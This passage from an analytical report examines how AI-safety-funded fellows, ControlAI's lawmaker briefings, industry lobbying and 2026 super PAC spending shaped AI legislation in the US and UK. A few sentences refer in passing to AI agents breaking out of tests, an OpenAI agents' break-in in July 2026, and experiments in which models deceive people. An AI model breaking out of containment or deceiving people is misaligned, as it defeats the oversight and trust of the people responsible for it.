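Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". He thought fellows should not draft laws or brief members on subjects where their backers could gain. The fellows' backers had financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme, sat on Anthropic's board.

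Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI grant had supported safety work and was not an investment. He said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and he denied that money motivated the group, its funders or its grantees. Moskovitz promised that any return on his Anthropic shares would go back into philanthropy. RAND faced a similar question because its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had just joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. RAND's spokesperson called him "financially disinterested" and said no funder could influence RAND's analysis.

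Stretton's description doesn't fit Horizon well, because Horizon is a charity, not an AI company. His rule would also disqualify fellows in other fields whom few people object to. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, sends members to Congress as fellows, and its *Former Congressional Fellows talk about the Hill* describes how one of them helped draft the ADVANCE Act, a law on nuclear energy. Still, Moskovitz's promise removes only the personal side of the conflict, because his philanthropy has more to spend if Anthropic prospers.

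Other critics thought the arrangement hid where the fellows came from. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked Politico's readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a nominally independent foundation, and he wanted full disclosure. Levine said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, but that even then Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows.

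Politico found some of the fellows' placements on Horizon's own website, although Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Horizon was less open about its funding, and its executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, would not say what share still came from Open Philanthropy.

Tax filings have since shown where some of Horizon's money came from. The grants listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* total about $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. A 2023 grant of $11.8 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, made up 39% of that. Another 58% came through three large charities that pass on other people's donations. The original donors of that money are mostly unknown and may include Moskovitz and Tuna, so Skaggs had a good case for fuller disclosure.

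Zwetsloot also said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Even without screening, Horizon could recruit disproportionately from people worried about extinction by advertising on effective altruism websites, but it also advertises more widely, as in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

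Deborah Raji's main worry, which she described to Politico, was that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could push Congress towards licences that only a few companies could obtain, which would entrench firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine argued the reverse, that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems.

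Both effects are possible. A licence required only for the most powerful models does not burden a small start-up until it tries to compete with the leaders, when it may become a serious obstacle. The companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman favoured it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it looked "like picking winners". Their disagreement counts against the suspicion that fellows were promoting a single industry plan.

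### Other suppliers

TechCongress has placed more technologists in Congress than Horizon has. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports 140 TechCongress fellows, all in Congress. Horizon has placed more than 100, according to a job advertisement it ran on MisuJob, but that figure includes placements in agencies and think tanks. Travis Moore, a former aide to a House Democrat, founded TechCongress because he had struggled to find experts when technology questions came up. He copied a programme that has brought health professionals to Washington since 1973.

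TechCongress's fellows cover a wide range of subjects. Victoria Houed, who hoped to work on consumer protection, joined the office of the Speaker of the House, where she worked on a broadband bill and an antitrust report on digital markets. The 15 fellows of 2026 advise on subjects including AI, data privacy, export controls and energy, according to TechCongress's *Where They're Serving*. TechCongress isn't an ethics organisation, but data privacy and the power of large technology companies are closer to the concerns of AI ethics researchers than to those of safety researchers.

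The American Association for the Advancement of Science also places fellows in Congress, and technology companies have helped pay for some who work on AI. Stretton's complaint about industry applies more directly to this arrangement than to Horizon's, because these companies have an immediate stake in the rules.

Hammond's think tank instead runs the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which trains people who already work in Congress or the administration, so it adds knowledge to an office but no staff. The Federation of American Scientists has fellows working on AI safety policy, including how the government evaluates frontier models, as it announced in *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026).

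AI ethics and civil rights groups have relied more visibly on briefings. In late September 2023, several of them, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League, held one at the Capitol on how existing AI systems threaten civil rights, and Senator Cory Booker attended, according to Politico. A briefing can draw a senator's attention to a problem, but it doesn't provide someone to draft the bill. Raji thought this loose alliance was badly outmatched in money and organisation by the groups Open Philanthropy funded.

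She may be right, but this is hard to check. Open Philanthropy's grants in the table total about $121 million, and there is no comparable total for the foundations that fund AI ethics and civil rights groups. A fair comparison would count only grants for AI policy work over the same years, which is difficult for organisations like the American Civil Liberties Union that work on many subjects besides AI. It would also exclude CSET's funding for work unrelated to catastrophic risk. Both camps had less to spend than the industry, since five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 alone, according to Lazzaro.

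### The network since 2023

Horizon's yearly spending rose from $222,005 in 2022 to $4.2 million in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024, according to Grantable. In 2026 it added a level for senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience and may lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. It also offers an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced people who can start sooner.

Many former fellows stay in government. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time, and the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* listing claims that more than 90% move into full-time government jobs. TechCongress reports a narrower measure, the number who become permanent congressional staff. By the end of 2025, 30 of its 130 fellows had done so and five more were about to, according to *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). People who apply to such programmes presumably want to work in government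 anyway, so these figures don't show how many careers the fellowships changed. But a fellow who becomes a committee aide may advise legislators for many years after the donor stops paying.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funds Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the OpenAI agents' break-in of July 2026. Legislators who want an independent account of an accident may therefore depend on the same donor as the fellows who brief them. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the next wave of this money at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock market listings. If so, the conflict of interest is larger than it was in 2023. It need not make the network friendlier to AI companies, though, since grantees who call for a halt to AI development are arguing for a policy that would probably shrink their own future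 budgets.

Critics on the right now make a complaint that came mainly from AI ethics researchers and government watchdogs in 2023. In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* objected to Horizon's ties to effective altruism and to its fellows' work on export controls for advanced chips. It also reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, so it is hard to describe the programme as a Democratic project.

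The attacks became much harsher in September 2026. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) linked organisations that warn about AI to allies of Anthropic. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology dangerous. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes this language as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before that anxiety leads to legislation.

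The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* went further and alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI down. Its evidence was shared donors, past jobs and accounts on an effective altruism forum. Such links show that people know each other and often agree, but not that they planned a campaign together. The student paper's examples include Ted Lieu's kill-switch bill, although Lieu had publicly expressed worry about extinction since 2023.

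### Whether fellows change a member's priorities

Hall and Deardorff would expect fellows to help members act on concerns they already have and seldom to give them new ones, but that assumes members know what they want. In the offices that turn to Hammond, the member wants to do something on AI but hasn't said what, so whoever writes the first memo may decide whether the bill deals with pandemics or hiring software. A fellow could have much more influence there than the theory suggests.

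To find out whether a fellow changes which AI problems a lawmaker works on, a researcher would need to compare the lawmaker's bills, letters and hearing questions from before and after the fellow arrived, sorted by problem. Offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one would make a good comparison group because they had shown the same interest. The study should also track which issues the office dropped to make room and whether its interest in AI lasted after the fellow left. No such study appears to exist for AI fellows.

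A few cases suggest that fellows may have influenced legislation. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. National security hawks in Congress also support limits on chip sales to China, so Banks had enough reason to introduce the bill without the fellow's advice.

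Blumenthal's language changed a lot between May and July 2023. A Horizon fellow worked for him that year, but his spokesperson would not tell Politico whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and said only that the senator made his own decisions. A dated draft or memo could show whether the fellow suggested the plan, worked out the details of something Blumenthal had already chosen, or had nothing to do with it.

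Matheny made a bolder claim for RAND at an internal meeting in October 2023, where he said that its analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming executive action, according to the Washington Examiner. As chief executive, he had reason to stress his staff's impact when speaking to them, and the White House and federal agencies made these decisions, not Congress.

Horizon's supporters have mostly measured outcomes other than whether its fellows change their bosses' priorities. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors, praises Horizon's placements and reports that every fellow interviewed credited Horizon with influencing their decision to enter public service, but it does not address their bosses' priorities in that passage.

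The nuclear fellows are the clearest example of what such help can achieve. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* reports that one fellow helped draft the ADVANCE Act and that others worked on it in later years until it passed in June 2024. The society has an interest in claiming credit, and the bill's sponsors may have wanted it all along. But successive fellows can evidently keep work on a bill going for years, which would be valuable to either side of the AI debate even if no legislator changed their mind.

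## Private briefings, lobbying and election spending

A fellow works for one legislator for a year or more, while a briefing takes less than an hour, so even a small group can brief a large part of a parliament. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, has been trying to do this since late 2024. Its campaign is unusually well documented, but most of the figures come from ControlAI or people connected with it.

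### How ControlAI briefs lawmakers

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is a first-hand account by Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures. She first looked for parliamentarians already interested in AI, but that was slow, so she began writing to people she had no connection with, and kept writing until they answered. Those who agreed got a 45-minute meeting, usually with two ControlAI staff. She then asked them to support a public statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested.

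She estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. Few had anyone to ask about it, since an MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Several people told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

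Her pitch relies heavily on authority. She thinks a stranger warning that AI could cause human extinction will not seem credible, so she starts with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement and lets the lawmaker read the list of signatories. Some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then explains that developers train AI systems without fully understanding how they work, and asks why AI should face weaker safety standards than bridges, drugs or aircraft. She also brings newspaper articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep, and cites a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to run.

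Lawmakers and their staff raised several objections. Some suspected that chief executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investors. García Martínez answered that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were warning about it too, and that some employees had risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. A staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any unacceptable project. Others asked how anyone could manage powerful AI when governments had failed to get videos of suicides off the internet.

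Starting with famous names makes sense in a 45-minute meeting with someone new to the subject. But a lawmaker who then signs may be showing trust in Hinton and Bengio more than a judgement about superintelligence. AI ethics researchers could also produce an impressive list of names, and García Martínez does not mention any lawmaker asking what those researchers thought.

### What the statement commits a signatory to

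ControlAI's statement opens by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chief executives have called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. It then praises specialised AI in fields such as medicine, and says that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It ends by asking the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

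A signatory personally endorses only the text's claim about security and its call for regulation. The text attributes the warning about extinction to scientists and executives, and anyone can agree that they gave it. García Martínez reads more into a signature, taking it as an acknowledgement that AI poses an extinction risk. The Labour government had also promised binding regulation, so a Labour MP could sign without breaking with the party. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many lawmakers expect, or even fear, human extinction.

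### Testing the campaign's figures

Two members of the Torchbearer Community, one writing as lgonza, wrote the fullest assessment of the campaign. They conclude that donors worried about extinction should give ControlAI more money. They disclose that some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer, that the two groups collaborate, and that ControlAI commented on a draft of the assessment.

They report 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after about 16 months. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in devolved legislatures. About three full-time advisers had held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who did not support the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5% signed.

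These figures suggest that many signatures came without a briefing. If all 160 meetings had been with new people who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would give about 78 signatures, or 62% of the total. The rest presumably signed by email or before their meeting began, as some did according to the assessment. Emails from ControlAI's subscribers account for few of these signatures. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which won an estimated five to ten supporters.

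In May 2025, only about a third of the lawmakers briefed had signed. Practice may have improved the pitch since then, and lawmakers probably find it safer to sign once a hundred colleagues have. Neither figure predicts how the rest of Parliament would respond, because lawmakers who accept a stranger's invitation to discuss AI risk are likely to be more receptive than those who ignore it.

lgonza and the co-author call this one of the fastest and most resource-efficient campaigns they found in recent British politics. They compared it with eight others, three of which also sought named support from MPs for a particular policy:

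| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all signatories | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 5.8 |
| ControlAI, MPs only | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

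Among MPs alone, ControlAI gained supporters much more slowly than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. It was faster than Zero Hour at Westminster, but Zero Hour's average covers more than five years, and a fairer comparison would use only its first 16 months. The assessment also describes ControlAI's request as high-commitment and cites public support for specific legislation as an example of such a request. But ControlAI's statement does not name a bill, whereas Zero Hour's supporters backed one.

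Another comparison depends on a questionable percentage. The assessment says ControlAI reached 8.9% of parliamentarians, more than the 6.8% of councillors who signed a pledge on Palestine. The 8.9% appears to be 125 parliamentarians out of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses, but 32 of the 125 sit in other legislatures. Without them, the share is about 6.6%, slightly below the councillors' 6.8%.

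The claim about resources is better supported. The Big Ask had an estimated 10 to 20 people lobbying Parliament and about 200,000 members of the public writing to MPs, while ControlAI started with no contacts, on a subject few lawmakers had considered.

In December 2025, TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) relayed a Guardian report of more than 100 supporters. In late July 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) put the number at more than 125. Recruitment seems to have slowed a great deal after 2025. Outsiders can check the many supporters whose names are public, but MPs do not have to disclose their meetings, so ControlAI's conversion rate remains its own claim.

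Supporters also differ in what they want. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the effort in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean formally recognizing superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, but also making "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities.

### From signature to parliamentary action

The assessment credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and one amendment by May 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records a peer urging the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international prohibition. ControlAI wants the same things, but the peer had first spoken on the subject as a hereditary member in their twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*. A briefing may therefore have supplied the demands,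 but not the peer's initial interest in the subject. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath named ControlAI in a speech as part of an emerging coalition, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026).

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went furthest. In December 2025 he quoted ControlAI's statement in a LabourList article, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. In March 2026 he tabled the amendment, which would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 other MPs sponsored it with him. In September he introduced a bill that ControlAI had written to ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

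ControlAI's draft bill is an almost pure legislative subsidy. On its website, ControlAI invites parliamentarians to "table our bill". The draft is also much clearer evidence of outside influence on legislation than a fellow placed in a senator's office, because it is public and anyone can compare it with the text Sobel introduced.

Hall and Deardorff expected lobbyists to concentrate on their allies, but ControlAI writes to everyone. Its cold emails could still be a way to find allies, since the expensive help, such as lawyers and drafting, went to a man who had already signed.

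On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support Sobel's bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their letter is better evidence of commitment than the earlier statement because it asked for a specific ban. But the briefings weren't the only reason to sign, since the letter came after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of tests, and three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The government declined to support the bill, and British bills without government support rarely become law.

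ControlAI took its private briefings to Canada, where one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, claims in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that this work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Miotti, Max Tegmark and Malo Bourgon testified there. If Miotti is right, private briefings can determine which experts a committee later hears in public.

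### Industry's meetings with ministers

AI companies have far more contact with the British government than ControlAI does. Using official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, accounted for 314, or nearly five a week. They found 8.7 industry voices there for each non-industry voice. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices.

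No independent count seems to exist, and the published figures are slightly inconsistent. If all 314 meetings were with industry, a ratio of 8.7 to one implies about 36 non-industry voices, not the published 28. If the 314 include both groups, it implies about 32. Meetings with several guests might explain the difference. The disclosures also cover a different period from the campaign, which began in December 2024 and ran into 2026, although the assessment treats the two periods as the same. Anyone could repeat the count from the public records, but they would have to judge which meetings were about AI from the few words departments usually use to describe a meeting's purpose.

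Even an exact count would not show how much more influence industry has than ControlAI. Ministers propose most of the laws that pass, control departments' budgets and can act without a vote. A backbencher can ask questions, join a debate or table an amendment that the government will probably defeat. One useful meeting with a minister could therefore influence policy as much as dozens of backbench briefings. But ministers also meet technology companies about investment, public contracts and data centres, and many of those meetings may not have been about AI's dangers.

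The disclosures also leave out much of the lobbying on both sides. They omit meetings with backbenchers, so they don't show the companies' work in Parliament, which MPs told García Martínez was common. They omit meetings with special advisers too. ControlAI says it has briefed the prime minister's office, which is more access than its single ministerial meeting suggests. A fair comparison would count both groups' meetings with the same kind of politician, but British rules do not require anyone to publish meetings with backbenchers.

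### Dinners and lobbying in Washington

AI executives in the United States also met legislators privately before the rules on AI had taken shape. Sam Altman, for example, held a dinner with lawmakers in 2023. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought such events helped explain why Altman's Senate hearing was so friendly. She also accused executives such as Eric Schmidt of encouraging the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand, which she called "a convenient narrative" because it shifts responsibility from elected officials to the industry.

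The tone of one hearing is weak evidence for the effect of a dinner, even though West had advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI and knew Washington well. Altman had come asking for regulation, and senators used to hostile technology executives might have welcomed that anyway. A better test would compare the questions from senators who had met him privately beforehand with those from senators who had not. Blumenthal's letter of September 2026 showed that the goodwill did not last.

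The industry's spending on AI lobbying is hard to measure because companies report a single quarterly total for federal lobbying and list the issues it covered, without dividing the money among them. The nearly $69 million that five large technology companies spent on lobbying in 2022 therefore includes competition law, privacy and every other subject they lobbied on. That total also predates most of Congress's work on AI, so it is a poor guide to current spending.

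ControlAI's American operation is tiny by comparison. In about nine months, it briefed 18 members of Congress, and aides in more than 90 offices, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. Miotti says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that his organisation has also shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. Like Sobel's bill, it would prohibit superintelligence.

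### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political committees with opposite aims spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026. They worked mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules in place of state laws. The other, Public First, was founded by two former members of Congress, one from each party, and supports candidates who want stricter regulation. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta also set up its own super PAC, partly to oppose state regulation.

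The fundraising figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half the money, and AI safety advocates |
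| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future won a larger share of its races mainly because it gave money to many candidates in safe seats. It did badly in contested ones. Two committees, one of them its Republican arm, together spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Leading the Future also supported Republicans who lost in Montana and North Carolina. Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans, in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere.

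The most expensive direct fight was over Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI law. In a Democratic primary for the House, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June, so money alone can't explain the result. The first attack may have helped Bores. He had been far from the front of a crowded field, and becoming the industry's first target raised his profile, according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

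Leading the Future beat Bores but lost donor support as a result. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman abandoned a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

Both networks spent mostly on primaries, where few people vote and candidates are less well known. According to The Intercept's analysis of official records, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), primary spending had reached $50.7 million by late October. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, so the November results are a poor test of how much AI money can influence elections.

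The election results are not a clear vote on AI. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. In another exit poll result, cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But that question combined two subjects, and a voter angry about a data centre may have no opinion on language models. Polls before the election had found AI fairly low among voters' priorities, according to HR NEWS.

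A super PAC can influence lawmakers without winning many races if other lawmakers avoid the subject for fear of becoming its next target. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, accused Leading the Future of trying to do this. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress now fear voters on this issue much more than they fear pro-AI spending. Both claims are hard to test because nobody can count the bills that members were too afraid to write. Opponents of regulation also need fewer senators on their side than supporters do, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

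Candidates did not always agree with the donors who backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. The winning candidates backed by Public First do not all share the AI safety researchers' framing either. Manny Rutinel of Colorado wrote a state law aimed largely at discrimination by automated systems, a typical concern of AI ethics researchers. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina promised to regulate chatbots and demand transparency. AI safety donors may have helped elect a Congress that is more in favour of regulation in general, without determining which harms it will regulate.

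### Do ethics and civil rights groups run similar campaigns?

AI ethics and civil rights groups also brief legislators. One example is the civil rights briefing at the Capitol in September 2023. In March 2024, the peer who opened a Lords debate on a bill to regulate AI thanked "all the organisations" that had sent briefings or met him, according to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024). But no ethics or civil rights group appears to have published a record of staff, meetings and signatures like ControlAI's. Their campaigns may be smaller, or the groups may not keep count in the same way.

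Ethics groups cannot have had much contact with the ministers responsible for AI in Britain. Ministers at the lead department heard 28 voices from outside industry on AI in total, and ethics groups can have been only some of those. ControlAI had no meetings there, so neither camp came close to matching the companies' contact with ministers.

MPs can also take up present harms without a briefing campaign, because a scandal gives them a reason to act. TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026) records a February 2026 statement whose signatories urged the government to pass strong AI regulation, citing sexualised imagery and the conduct of Grok, the chatbot on X. They wanted legislation "focussed wholly on artificial intelligence", which is close to what ControlAI was asking for at the time, though for a different reason.

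ControlAI's method would suit an ethics group well enough. It takes a few advisers, a short statement and many emails, and if García Martínez's impression of lawmakers is right, they know as little about automated welfare decisions as about superintelligence. Agreeing on one request might be harder, since ethics researchers work on problems as different as biased lending software, workplace surveillance and the use of artists' work. If an ethics group tried it, the number of lawmakers who signed both its statement and ControlAI's would be some evidence of whether the two causes compete for the same supporters.

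## Experiments on what legislators respond to

The lawmakers ControlAI met all heard much the same pitch, so its signatures cannot show whether a different message would have worked better. A randomised experiment can test this by assigning messages to legislators at random, so that a large difference in response probably comes from the messages and not from the kind of legislator who received each one. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports such an experiment on AI policy in the American state legislatures.

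### Stories and expert information

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all roughly 7,300 state legislators. Every email included an invitation to a webinar on AI that December, and the researchers randomly assigned the rest of the text. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with fact sheets, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each email also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics, making six versions. One ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The competition stories were about the rivalry between the United States and China.

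An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on a link to further material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The ethics and competition framings did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff, who ran the experiment, write in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) that this was true regardless of party. They were surprised that stories and the ethics framing did so well, because they had seen governments respond to AI mostly by seeking more technical expertise and policymakers talk about it mostly as a source of innovation.

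The abstract doesn't give the control group's engagement rate, so the practical size of these increases is unclear. If 10% of control offices engaged, expert information would have raised the share to 12.8% and stories to 13.4%. If only 2% engaged, either strategy would have added less than one percentage point. Even at the 10% rate, the gap between stories and expert information would be only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance with about 2,400 offices in each group.

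The control emails were also a weak baseline. A legislator may ignore a description of an unfamiliar think tank but open almost any email about AI. The increases may therefore show that offices prefer news about a subject to news about the sender, which would be unsurprising. The comparison between the ethics and competition emails avoids this problem, since both came from the same sender and offered similar material.

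Legislators' offices were as ready to read about a wrongful arrest as about competition with China, which is encouraging for AI ethics researchers. But industry and security specialists favour the China framing, not AI safety researchers. None of the emails warned of loss of control or extinction, so the experiment cannot show whether AI safety or AI ethics researchers would have got more attention.

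A click also doesn't show agreement. A legislator might open the story about Williams and still vote to buy facial recognition for the police. In many offices, an aide probably clicked. Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. That is consistent with aides reading much of the email, but legislators with more resources may also have more time to read it themselves.

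Engagement can also depend on things unrelated to the argument. In four randomised trials, researchers at Penn State emailed fact sheets on subjects such as COVID-19 and police violence to state legislators and to state and federal staff. Their paper *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* reports that the two things that most often helped were putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and writing to members of the relevant committee. How common the problem was in the legislator's state made little difference.

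A story that gets attention may still reduce support for the policy it is meant to promote. In an article on childcare policy, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) reported that stories can have this effect on state legislators' support. Schiff and Schiff did not measure support, so the stories in their emails could have reduced it without their knowing.

Their results may also be out of date. Legislators in states without AI laws were significantly more likely to engage, perhaps because the subject was new to them, and it is new to far fewer legislators now. The similarity between the parties may not have lasted either. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff observe that early American AI policymaking appeared bipartisan and examine what changed.

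### Whether officials accept expert evidence

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021) measured changes of mind rather than clicks. Lee surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. The literature he cites covers rent control, genetically engineered crops and HIV infection through drug injection. People often accept evidence that suits their party and dismiss the rest, so Lee chose debates that differed in which party would welcome the evidence.

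He compared officials who had seen the evidence with others who had not, and compared the same officials' answers before and after seeing it. In both comparisons, officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whichever party it favoured. This is good news for anyone who briefs legislators, but it comes from a survey, where officials lost nothing by agreeing with findings a researcher had just shown them. A legislator who accepts the same evidence in public may have to defy a party leader or a donor.

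Lee's result is also hard to apply to the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, because he used findings that experts had largely settled. Ethics researchers can show legislators measured differences in how accurately software classifies faces. Safety researchers can show experiments in which models deceive people, and since the summer of 2026 they can point to real break-ins by AI agents. But they rely on expert judgement for the probability of extinction. Hatz and colleagues cite a large survey in which AI researchers gave non-negligible probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Officials could read that result as a warning from the people who know most or as proof that nobody knows.

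If legislators respond to AI evidence as the officials in Lee's experiment did, ethics researchers probably have the advantage wherever they can offer a measurement. But the legislators who spoke of extinction in 2023 were responding to warnings from scientists, not to a settled finding. The experiment doesn't show how much a famous scientist's opinion counts when other experts reject it.

### Briefings from a legislative staffer

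Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, studied a commitment that legislators make in public. He worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group with no formal powers, in a southern state legislature that he does not name. He prepared briefings on 16 bills meant to help veterans and arranged individual meetings with 76 members of the lower house. He randomly selected four of the bills for each member and explained the problem, the proposed change in the law and the cost. One of his sample handouts covers a bill to stop military training courses from using up students' scholarship eligibility, which would cost more than $200,000 a year.

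Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted. He then checked which bills each legislator had cosponsored (added their name to in support). Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had explained to them and 8.1% of the others. Adjusted for differences between bills and between legislators, the effect was 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4).

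This amounted to about one extra cosponsorship for every 20 explanations of a bill. Zelizer correctly describes it as an increase of more than 60%, but the percentage makes the effect sound larger.

One bill helped test whether legislators were just being agreeable. It had a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefing on it was critical. The sponsor later corrected the error and asked for support, but the legislators Zelizer had briefed were 16 percentage points less likely than the others to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. This is only one bill, and the cosponsorship result is statistically weak, but the briefings apparently gave legislators information they could use against a bill as well as for it.

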